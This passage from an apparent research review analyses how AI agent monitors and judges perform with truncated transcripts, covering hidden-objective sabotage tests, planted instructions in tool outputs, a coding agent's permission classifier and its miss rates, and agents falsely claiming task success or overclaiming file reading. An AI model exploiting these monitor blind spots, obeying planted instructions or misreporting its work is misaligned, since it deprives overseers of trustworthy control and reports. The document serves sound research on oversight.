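Liu and colleagues scored 2,849 actions in 167 runs this way, ranked the actions within each run and measured how far each one moved from its rank under the shortest view. Adding the feedback, a single tool output, moved actions by 1.95 places on average, and showing the whole run moved them by 3.30. Randomly shuffling a list of $n$ items moves each by an average of $(n^2-1)/3n$ places, or about 5.7 here, since the runs average 17 actions. Adding the feedback therefore moved actions about a third as far as a random shuffle would, and showing the whole run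 moved them more than half as far.

In one of these runs, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table shows JEV's scores for some of the 12 steps.

| Step | Action | Up to the action | With feedback | Plus 25% of the rest | Plus 50% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
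| 6 | Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Takes the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 12 | Puts the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

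Opening the microwave ranked last of the 12 actions under the shortest view and fourth with the whole run. Feedback didn't help, because an open microwave doesn't look like progress toward putting a mug in a cabinet. The score rose to 0.66 once JEV could see the next step, in which the agent heats the mug. Going to the microwave came one step earlier, and its score also rose only once JEV could see the heating. In this run, a monitor that waited two steps before scoring each action would have got much of the benefit of seeing the whole run.

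The study doesn't show that the changed rankings are more accurate, because it never compares them with correct ones. In the mug example, the rankings improved but were still partly wrong. Even with the whole run visible, putting the cold mug away scored 0.60, more than taking it out or going to the microwave. Putting it away was a detour, and the question given to JEV included an instruction not to treat an unnecessary detour as useful because of later success.

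Liu and colleagues labeled some actions in a separate set of 462 runs as either achieving a subgoal or changing nothing. JEV scored the first kind 0.36 higher on average, but the researchers tested JEV only with the whole run in view, so the result doesn't show what a shorter view would lose. In another test, the average score for an action at a critical point rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when JEV could see the whole run. All of those runs ended in success, so a judge that scored every action higher after seeing a successful ending would produce the same rise.

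The best evidence on accuracy is indirect. Liu and colleagues trained a small agent with JEV's scores as an extra reward, on the same household tasks and in a simulated web shop, and then measured how many tasks the agent completed. They also tried asking JEV a second question: how likely the agent was to complete the task after the action.

| Question | What JEV saw | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
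|---|---|---|---|
| Did the action help? | Run up to the action | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Did the action help? | Whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Will the task succeed? | Run up to the action | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Will the task succeed? | Whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| No scores from JEV | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |

When the judge was asked about usefulness, showing it the whole run raised the trained agent's results by almost five points in both settings. When it was asked about success, showing it the whole run lowered results by almost ten points on household tasks. Once the judge can see the ending, the question about success has nearly the same answer for every action in the run, so the scores no longer distinguish useful actions from useless ones. The figures average three evaluations of each trained agent, but there was apparently only one training run per setting, so some of the differences could be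 due to chance.

A judge that sees the whole run can also misjudge a step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents from points within failed runs. They found that in 66% of cases, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the step that people or model judges had marked as the first mistake.

### Stopping at the first risky action

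In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared full runs with head-only versions, which keep only the start of a run and have known faults. Their agents make dangerous mistakes without an attacker, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact. The runs average 24 steps. For the head-only test, they cut each of 400 risky runs right after the first risky action and added 400 sections from the start of safe runs. The full set has the same 400 risky runs but only 136 safe ones.

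The paper's main score averages the F1 scores for safe and risky runs. The best model scored 80.3 on full runs and 64.4 on the cut ones. But F1 depends on the mix of safe and risky runs, so these figures are not directly comparable. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the mix, and both can be calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Recall, full → cut | False-alarm rate, full → cut | Balanced accuracy, full → cut |
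|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% → 40.3% | 24.3% → 6.5% | 81.6% → 66.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% → 45.0% | 40.4% → 13.0% | 72.5% → 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5% → 30.5% | 2.2% → 4.3% | 66.1% → 63.1% |

The two stronger judges missed far more risky runs after the cut but also raised fewer false alarms, so GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy fell by less than half as much as Claude's. Qwen3-8B's average F1 rose from 50.6 to 58.7, while its balanced accuracy fell by three points. An evaluator who looked only at F1 would conclude that the cut had helped this judge.

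Some of the recall is lost because the cut leaves fewer risky steps to catch, rather than because it removes evidence about the first one. The risky runs contain about 2.3 risky steps on average, and the cut leaves only one. If Claude had a 40% chance of catching each risky step independently, it would flag roughly two thirds of the full runs. That would account for more than half of the gap between 40% and 87.5%. The rest could come from seeing the consequences of a mistake, such as an email arriving at the wrong address.

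Web agents' failures also become easier to recognize as a run goes on. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), a monitor that read the agent's actions and the resulting feedback had an area under the ROC curve of 0.743 in the middle of runs and 0.778 late in runs on one benchmark. Comparisons between stages are easy to get wrong, though. As *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) explains, cutting every run at a set percentage of its length, such as 50%, reveals its final length, which a live monitor wouldn't know. Cutting at a fixed step avoids this, but runs that end earlier drop out, so results for later steps cover a different set of runs.

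### How many preceding steps to show

Monitors that judge the current step can differ in how far back they look. In January 2026, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues tested four options in *StepShield*. Language models scripted the coding agents' behavior, and in half of the runs the agent does something unauthorized at some point, such as copying passwords to an outside server. GPT-4.1-mini judged the steps one by one, and only its first alarm in each run counted.

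The main measure is the early-intervention rate. Let $s_r$ be the first unauthorized step and $s_d$ the step at which the judge first raises an alarm. Then

$$\text{EIR}_3 = \frac{\text{rogue runs with } s_r \le s_d \le s_r + 3}{\text{rogue runs with any alarm}}$$

Runs the judge never flags don't lower this rate, but alarms before the first violation do. The last column of the table shows the rate multiplied by recall, which is the share of all rogue runs caught in time.

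| View | Early-intervention rate | Recall | All rogue runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.52 | 0.58 | 30% |
| Three preceding steps | 0.56 | 0.60 | 34% |
| Five preceding steps | 0.59 | 0.62 | 37% |
| All preceding steps | 0.55 | 0.60 | 33% |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that five steps is the best window and that a longer history dilutes the signal with irrelevant early steps. The test is too small to support this. It used 1,278 runs, of which 639 were rogue. At these recall rates, the early-intervention rates are based on about 396 flagged runs for five steps and 383 for all steps. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 0.04 difference between those rates has a standard error of about 0.035 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.11. The difference in recall is even less certain. Both views covered the same runs, so a paired comparison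 might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

The gain from adding some history is better supported. Adding the five preceding steps to the current one raised the share of rogue runs caught in time by about six percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6.

The "five preceding" and "all preceding" views are also identical for the first six steps of any run. The runs have 3 to 20 steps, and the rule used to place the first violation would put it at step 6 or earlier in about 60% of them. Any dilution before the violation could therefore come only from the other 40%. A breakdown by violation position could reveal it, but the paper gives one only for the five-step window.

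When the judge saw at most five earlier steps, the early-intervention rate fell from 0.71 in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20 steps. A longer history can't explain this decline, because the window limited how much the judge saw. Some of the decline comes from the measure itself, since an alarm can't be more than three steps late in a very short run.

The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates for the four views either, so the judge might have caught more with five steps partly because it raised more alarms. With five steps, it flagged 36.4% of the clean runs in this set. It did much better on a separate set of 216 runs built from new incidents, where its early-intervention rate was 0.89 and its false-alarm rate was 5.6%. Felicia and colleagues didn't vary the window on that set, so five steps might not be the best choice for runs where the judge works well, even if it is for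 the set where it did worse.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes a similar comparison, at a matched false-alarm rate, between detectors that read only the current tool output and detectors that read the run so far. The attacks arrive in fragments over several steps. When both kinds of detector could use the length of the tool output as a clue, those that read only the current output caught more attacks (77.8% against 65.2%). Without that clue, those that read the run so far caught more (44.4% against 30.4%).

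### The beginning or the end of a reasoning trace

None of these experiments compares the start of a record with its end at the same length. Zhai, Yan and colleagues made this comparison for mathematical reasoning in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (May 2026). They took 120 correct reasoning traces on MATH-500 benchmark problems from each of four models and kept between 5% and 95% of each trace, taken from the start, the end, the middle or random positions. A judge then had to give the answer to the problem.

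The end of the trace was far more useful than the start for all four models. The judge recovered the answer every time from the end of QwQ-32B's traces, even when it saw only the last 5%. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, it did so at least 96% of the time at every length. When the judge saw the start instead, it needed at least half of the trace to recover the answer 75% to 85% of the time. Results for the middle and random parts were in between.

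A trace that has reached its answer usually states it near the end, so a judge given the last few steps often only has to read it. A judge given only the first steps has to finish the solution itself, and some judges can do this better than others. In a related test, Zhai and colleagues made each reasoning model stop partway through its own trace and answer. In six of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces. The model may have been able to solve those problems with almost no written reasoning. The start of a trace can therefore seem nearly useless or almost sufficient, depending on which model reads it.

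These results don't settle whether an evaluator should keep the start or the end of an agent's trace. All of the traces were correct, so a judge that accepted any final answer would have been right every time. In a failed trace, the end might state a wrong answer just as clearly. Finding an error is also a different task from recovering an answer, because the error may occur many steps before the conclusion and leave no sign there.

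The traces had no tool outputs either. A judge that can solve a math problem can check the answer from the problem alone. To judge a refund desk transcript, it also needs the tool outputs, and the relevant one could be anywhere in the transcript. Keeping the end would preserve the agent's account of what it did, and Advani found that such accounts could mislead judges even when they had the whole run.

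A search of recent preprints found no study that tested the same judge on the same agent transcripts, once with only the start and once with only the end. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares keeping the start, the end, or both ends of a trace, but its traces are used to train smaller models rather than given to a judge.

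## Removing tool outputs and keeping only the agent's actions

An evaluator can shorten a transcript without deleting any steps by capping or removing the tool outputs, which make up most of its length. An actions-only view usually drops the agent's reasoning as well. When a study compares "actions only" with a fuller transcript, the fuller one may include reasoning, tool outputs or both, so a difference in results can't be attributed to removing one of them without checking which were included.

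### What a list of actions reveals

Tool names and arguments are enough to show a forbidden call, calls in the wrong order or a missing required call. They can also show an obviously wrong argument, such as a refund larger than the customer asked for. Repeated calls are visible, and Lù and colleagues' judge found more looping web runs when it was not given the last page than when it was. But a repeated call may be a sensible retry after a timeout, and the timeout appears only in the tool output.

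The table gives some invented cases in which the missing output matters.

| What happened | What remains without tool outputs | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A payment failed and the agent moved on | A payment call that looks like any other | The judge assumes the payment went through |
| A search returned a warning and the agent ignored it | The search and the next action | The judge credits the agent with checking |
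| The agent reported a test result that no tool returned | The test command, and the claim if the view includes the reply | The judge assumes the result came from the test |
| A web page told the agent to email a file to a stranger | The email | The judge blames the agent alone |
| The agent used an order number from a listing | A number with no visible source | The judge thinks the agent made it up |

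An actions-only judge could see that the agent on Mohammadi's refund desk had skipped the eligibility check. It would struggle to tell that the agent had ignored a restocking fee, because the refund call contains the full amount but the fee appears only in the check's output.

### How much the reasoning adds

*Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Five agents worked on ten tasks from SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and personal chores such as handling email and bank payments. Each agent did each task once normally and once with an extra objective that the user hadn't asked for, such as leaking an access key. This gave 50 runs of each kind per condition.

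Most of the paper is about monitors that question the agent while it works, but two conditions involved no questions. The agent's instructions mentioned a possible review afterwards in one condition and live oversight, which never happened, in the other. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rated how suspicious each run looked. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | What the agent was told | Actions | Reasoning | Both |
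|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Possible later review | 0.693 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.5 | Possible live oversight | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Possible later review | 0.656 | 0.892 | 0.910 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Possible live oversight | 0.613 | 0.866 | 0.868 |

Adding the reasoning to the actions raised the score by 0.19 to 0.26, but adding the actions to the reasoning barely changed it. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide. For GPT-5.5 in the first row, the interval is 0.52 to 0.85 with actions alone and 0.82 to 1.00 with both. Shan and colleagues give no interval for the difference between views, though the difference has the same sign in every row.

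These figures don't measure the loss from removing tool outputs. The action view contains tool names and arguments, the reasoning view contains everything the agent wrote in words, and the combined view contains both. By these definitions, none of the views includes tool outputs. However, an appendix mentions tool results in the full record given to the final judges, so these judges may have had them. If both the action view and the combined view included tool results, the gap between them would still come from the reasoning.

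The labels also favor the reasoning. A run counts as positive if the agent received the extra objective, even if it never acted on it. The agents had instructions to write out a plan before every action, and in these conditions nobody told them to keep the objective private, so the reasoning could simply mention it. In the runs with a warning of live oversight, model judges found a direct attempt at the objective in only about 70%. Suppose the other 30% were indistinguishable from clean runs by their actions. A judge that recognized every attempt would then score

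$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

The actual scores of 0.61 and 0.67 would correspond to about 0.66 and 0.74 on the runs with an attempt. So the judges probably missed many incriminating actions, but some of their disadvantage may come from intentions that the agents never carried out.

An actions-only monitor did better in another part of the study. On five of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 read only the tool names and arguments and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100 after every action. With the alarm threshold at 75, it flagged 14 of the 25 runs with an extra objective and 1 of the 25 clean runs. With the threshold at 55, it flagged 20 runs with an extra objective and 6 clean runs. On one task, the alarms came too late to be useful because the agents had finished the extra objective before anything looked suspicious.

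Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had made an earlier comparison in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). They compared monitors that read an agent's actions and outputs with monitors that also read its reasoning, and found that the reasoning helped to detect reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Later results are more mixed. Shan and colleagues cite studies in which monitors did better with less information, in which the reasoning itself persuaded the monitor, and in which monitoring worked less well because the reasoning never stated the harmful influence openly. Reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but a judge that reads it also reads the agent's case for itself. (A later section covers the removal of reasoning from coding runs.)

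The "action-only" monitors in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) appear to read the model's final answer, not its tool calls. The paper studies models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Its action-only monitors did much worse than those that read the reasoning. In several examples, more passes made the answer shorter and removed the explanation that would have given the model away. The result is about how much a final answer reveals, so it has little bearing on lists of tool calls.

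### A judge in use without tool outputs

In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides whether a potentially risky action may go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, with the agent's other text and the tool outputs removed.

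Anthropic strips the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It strips the tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never sees the file. It can still block the agent from sending the passwords, because sending them there goes against what the user wanted.

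Besides saving tokens, removing the agent's messages and the tool outputs improved the performance of Anthropic's classifier on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. Showing only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic publishes no figures for these comparisons. It also added the messages and outputs together in the fuller version, so it is unclear which of them made the classifier worse.

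The view that Anthropic chose gave these results, where the first stage is a quick yes-or-no check and the second reconsiders whatever the first would block:

| Test set | Size | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's permission, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data out, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

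The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so its 95% interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. The lack of tool outputs doesn't seem to explain most of these misses. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

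Anthropic acknowledges one loss from removing tool outputs. If an agent cancels a job using a number the user never gave, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a listing or invented it. Even a number from a listing may identify the wrong job. In one incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A tool output would show where the number came from, though not necessarily who owned the job.

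According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by August 2026 Anthropic was giving the classifier some facts about the environment, namely whether there is uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and whether an upload's destination is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic added rules about handling data at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for the whole improvement. Still, providing a few checked facts is a promising alternative to showing everything, because they take little space and contain no text addressed to the judge.

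In auto mode, a separate detector scans tool outputs for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. An evaluator who copied only the classifier's input would leave out this check.

The cause of an action also matters less for a classifier that blocks actions than for an evaluator. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: excessive initiative, an honest mistake, a planted instruction or a goal of its own. Blocking works against all four, but an evaluator who wants to fix the agent has to tell them apart. The best evidence of a planted instruction is in the tool outputs, which the classifier doesn't receive.

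### Catching an agent that obeys a planted instruction

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on two kinds of attack: a user splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, and an instruction planted in a tool output. The clean runs for the second kind contain the same planted instructions, but the agent ignores them, so a monitor can't succeed just by spotting hostile text. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools. It was also the monitor for the results in the table, which are again areas under the ROC curve.

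| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole run so far | The agent's action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| The whole run so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| User messages and tool outputs | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 0.511 |

The monitor in the top row reads no tool outputs, so it never sees the planted instruction itself. It still caught 82% of the runs in which the agent obeyed the instruction, at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The agent's action often looks wrong even without the instruction that caused it. The monitor does read more than actions, though, because the agent's message usually includes some reasoning along with the tool call.

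Reading the whole run raised recall to 99.7% on planted instructions and from 78% to 94% on split requests. But the whole run adds the user's request, the earlier steps and the tool outputs all at once. The request alone might account for much of the gain, since a monitor needs it to tell whether an action was what the user wanted. No monitor in the paper's main comparison reads the whole run without the tool outputs, which would show how much of the gain comes from those outputs.

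The two monitors that read the whole run show that an evaluator can deal with hostile text without removing it. Both had the same evidence, but the one that judged the overall intent was close to chance on planted instructions. At any threshold, it flagged at least 63% of the clean runs, presumably because it reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. Pramod and colleagues largely fixed this by asking about the agent's action. The weaker monitor also scored every message, while the better one scored only the agent's. An evaluator whose judge reacts too strongly to tool outputs could try changing the question before removing them.

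### Claims of completion

A judge often needs to know what the tools returned to check an agent's claim that it finished a task. Advani tested judges on such claims in a second benchmark, AppWorld, where coding agents do chores in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents end a task by recording success or failure in a database. Three judges read the sequence of app calls without the results and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

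GPT-4o scored 0.537 at best, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 when it was given only the calls and 0.289 when it was also given the task. It scored 0.274 when a hint was added that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani takes this as evidence that judges fail to recognize false success.

The test can't show that, however, because the agent failed in all 200 runs. It recorded success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. The judges had to say whether the task was complete, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would give that answer with equal confidence every time and score exactly 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 do suggest that the judges found the falsely reported runs more convincing than the others. But the test included no real successes, so it is only weak evidence of how well judges catch false claims. It also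 had no version that included tool results, so it can't show how much removing them harms the judges' performance.

The calls did contain useful information. Advani trained a simple classifier on the call sequences, and it scored 0.953 at telling the two kinds of failure apart on new tasks. Agents that falsely recorded success had often only read data, while those that admitted failure had often tried repeatedly to change something. An actions-only view can therefore expose a false claim of success if the agent never made a call that could have achieved it. But if the agent made the right call and the call failed, the list of actions looks the same as after a success.

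On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Advani's judges did receive tool results but still performed close to chance. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. That may be right, but the judges may have read heavily shortened results. An appendix on the trained classifiers describes transcripts with each tool result cut to 300 characters and each call's arguments to 200. Advani doesn't state whether the judges read the same text. If they did, the "whole run" was already truncated, and a customer's order with several items could easily have exceeded 300 characters.

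A program can also extract the relevant facts from the tool outputs, so that the judge doesn't need the raw text. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review collections of files, and a program listed the files whose contents had reached each agent. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the agent's final work against that list. It counted a run as overclaiming if the agent said it had read files in full, had left at least one of them unopened and gave no qualification that excused the gap. The list is much shorter than the files and shows more directly what the agent received. This method works when the evaluator knows in advance which claim to check, but it wouldn't help with an unexpected false claim about what the files contained.

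### Capping outputs

In the production system described in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, a few log queries returned very large outputs while most other steps were short. Shortening the largest outputs accounted for most of the reduction in length.

That system limits the whole record to 50,000 characters, and rules mark each output as normal, a warning or an error. If the record is too long, the system shortens the longest normal outputs first, then warnings, then errors. Each type has a minimum length, which the system goes below only if the record still doesn't fit. Within an output, it keeps passages that relate to the task and the agent's action and don't repeat one another.

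The paper tested this on failed runs in which people had marked the failures. Using the shortened record, GPT-5-mini came within three steps of 64 of 77 marked failures on Magentic-One and 23 of 28 on τ-bench's retail tasks. AgentRx, which calls the same model several times per run, did so for 35 of 77 and 16 of 27. The totals differ slightly because they exclude runs in which a method reported no failure. Judging all 73 runs cost $0.42 with the shortened record and $2.46 with AgentRx.

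The comparison can't measure how much shortening the records hurt the judge's performance, because AgentRx also follows a different procedure and the paper never tests its own judge on the uncut records. On the retail tasks, the average record had only about 36,000 characters, so many would have fit within the limit uncut.

The paper also reports that, without a judge, the rules flagged at least one step in 25 of the 44 failed Magentic-One runs and 9 of the 29 retail runs. In one case they missed, the agent canceled a customer's whole order when the customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose. The call worked, so there was no error to flag. An evaluator who kept only outputs with error messages would lose the evidence for many failures of this kind.

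*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compares two ways of shortening more directly. Its judge looks for the error that caused a failure, using a compressed history that keeps different levels of detail. Replacing the compression with plain truncation lowered average accuracy on customer-service and coding runs by 21 points. This large drop is relative to another shortened record, though, and the test didn't vary a cap on individual tool outputs.

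Two other studies looked at caps on what the agent itself reads, so they don't measure a judge's accuracy. *TurnCost* (2026) found that coding agents followed a truncated output with a narrower query 77% of the time when the output included guidance on what to do next, and 44% of the time when it didn't. A judge with a fixed view can't ask for the missing part as an agent can, so a cap that barely slows an agent down could still hide a fault from the judge.

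*Harness or Model?* (2026) compared caps of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on tool outputs and found no clear effect on cost. Its logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any output had exceeded the smaller cap. They recommend recording each output's original length and whether the cap shortened it. A test of caps on what a judge sees would need the same records, because a cap that never shortened an output would appear harmless.

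## Finding the faulty step in incomplete logs

In *failure attribution*, a language model judge reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step where the failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this as a research problem for systems in which several agents, such as a planner, a web browser and a verifier, share the work. Its dataset, Who&When, contains labeled failure logs from 127 such systems.

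*Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge names the labeled step, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in one run, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step.

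Finding the faulty step often requires evidence from long before the end of a run, unlike many pass or fail verdicts. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people label the original error in 1,140 failed runs, which averaged 156 steps. The median run continued for another 48 steps after the error, and 28.4% of runs continued for more than 100. Keeping only the last 48 steps would therefore remove the error from about half of the runs. In one of these runs, a travel-planning agent recorded the nightly price of a room as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the room price unchanged.

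People find the task hard too. When two annotators labeled the same run for that benchmark, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts later settled the disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, so a judge that misses the labeled step hasn't necessarily given a bad answer.

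Cutting steps from a log can also look harmless because of where the labelled faulty steps fall. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on customer-service runs. Most of those agents had given up, and by convention the label then goes to the point where they did so. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that the researchers could confirm by replaying the agent's actions. On such data, a judge that saw only the last step could score very well. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best fixed-position rule from a judge's score.

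### Adding what each agent received

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Suppose a planner sets a price limit for a hotel, the program that passes messages between agents drops it, and the booking agent picks an expensive room. The booking agent's input would show that it never received the limit, but the log contains only outputs, so the agent seems to have ignored it.

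*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from records that include the inputs. A program between the agents and their language models copied every request, every response and the tool calls that followed. The runs come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team; and SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components. Of 380 runs, 220 failed and went into the benchmark. Three people with experience debugging such systems labeled them from the complete records and settled uncertain cases together.

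Each record has three parts. The *metadata* covers the whole run: the task, the agents and their prompts, the tools, and the system's documentation and code. The *inputs* are what an agent received at each step, including earlier messages and anything the system added. The *outputs* are what the agent wrote, plus any tool calls and their results.

Chen and colleagues removed the metadata, the inputs or both. The table shows the results for two judging methods, both using GPT-4o. One judge read everything at once, while the other was an agent that chose which steps to open. Both judges also received the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, the test results.

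| View | All at once: agent | All at once: step | Opening steps: agent | Opening steps: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full records improve accuracy by up to 76%, which Zhu and Pu (2026) quote as 76.5% in *TelemetrySuffBench*. This is a relative gain. The step accuracy of the judge that opened steps itself rose from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. The 76.5% comes from dividing 0.30 by 0.17, but it is too precise for rounded scores. The full-record score was 30.3% before rounding, and the lower score could be anything from 16.5% to 17.5%, so the relative gain could be between 73% and 84%.

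The gain in points is also uncertain because there were only 220 runs. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 21 points. Comparing the scores run by run might narrow that interval.

Chen and colleagues conclude that missing information affects step accuracy more than agent accuracy, because full records improved step accuracy by 76% and agent accuracy by only 22%. In percentage points, however, the gains are almost the same, at 13 and 12. Step accuracy has the larger relative gain mainly because it starts from a much lower base.

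The inputs and the metadata overlap. Removing only the metadata lowered the step-opening judge's step accuracy by 7 points, and removing only the inputs lowered it by 11, but removing both lowered it by 13 rather than 18. An agent's input usually repeats the task and may repeat its prompt, so either part can partly make up for the loss of the other. If an evaluator can store only one of them, the inputs look more useful for finding the step, though they are likely to take up far more space. None of the views removed tool results, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of cutting those.

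How the judge read the log mattered as much as which fields were missing. With the complete record, a judge that repeatedly halved the steps left to search found the faulty step in 12.9% of runs. A judge that read one step at a time and stopped at the first it considered decisive found it in 16.7%. Neither clearly beat the judge that read only the outputs, all at once. Letting a judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues call this a 10% improvement, which is again relative.

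Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs, where the judge located 8% of the early decisive steps, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of the late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effects of a bad plan may appear only after a long stretch of searching and replanning. The other two systems showed no such trend.

### Records that show a failure but not its origin

Zhu and Pu kept each run and its label fixed and changed only the evidence shown to the judge. Their program simulates a workflow in which several components must update one record, such as a support ticket or an order. In a faulty run, one component picks a valid reference that belongs to the wrong record. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference, the workflow updates the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. The program creates faulty runs in pairs that differ only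 in which component chose the wrong reference and at which step. There are 108 pairs and 96 clean runs.

Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every run in six views. Two of the views contain only fields that fit common logging standards, OpenTelemetry for software in general and OpenInference for AI applications. The table gives the range across the five models. "Detection" is the F1 score for telling faulty runs from clean ones.

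| View | What the judge sees | Detection | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole record | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content redacted | Every event and its status, with contents blanked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Metadata | Events, statuses, tool names and arguments, but no tool results | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry and OpenInference | Basic fields for tools, observations, statuses and links | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
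| Structural | Order, type, status and links of events | 82.7–100% | 0% |

The high detection scores are less impressive than they look because the final check marks the run as failed, and a judge that can see this status has little left to detect. Without such a check, scores on thin records might be much lower. Also, because 216 of the 312 runs are faulty, a judge that flagged every run would have an F1 score of 81.8%. The redacted view's lowest score is below that, and the structural view's lowest is barely above it.

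The judges scored low on finding the origin. With the metadata view, 97.9% of their answers named the update to the wrong record, which was a symptom of the earlier choice. With the structural view, they abstained in 47.7% of cases and named the final failure in 38.9%.

The result for the logging standards depends on which fields Zhu and Pu included. They used the same conservative set for both standards, although OpenInference also has conventions for recording model calls and retrieved context. A developer who records those fields might get better results than those in the table.

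In a second test, on 144 of the faulty runs, they removed particular kinds of evidence:

| Evidence shown | Correct origin step |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Everything except the choice of reference | 0% |
| Everything except what each reference points to | 9.0–66.0% |
| Everything except tool inputs, results and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Who acted, the choice, what it points to and the final comparison | 86.1–100% |
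| The same, without who acted | 5.6–61.8% |
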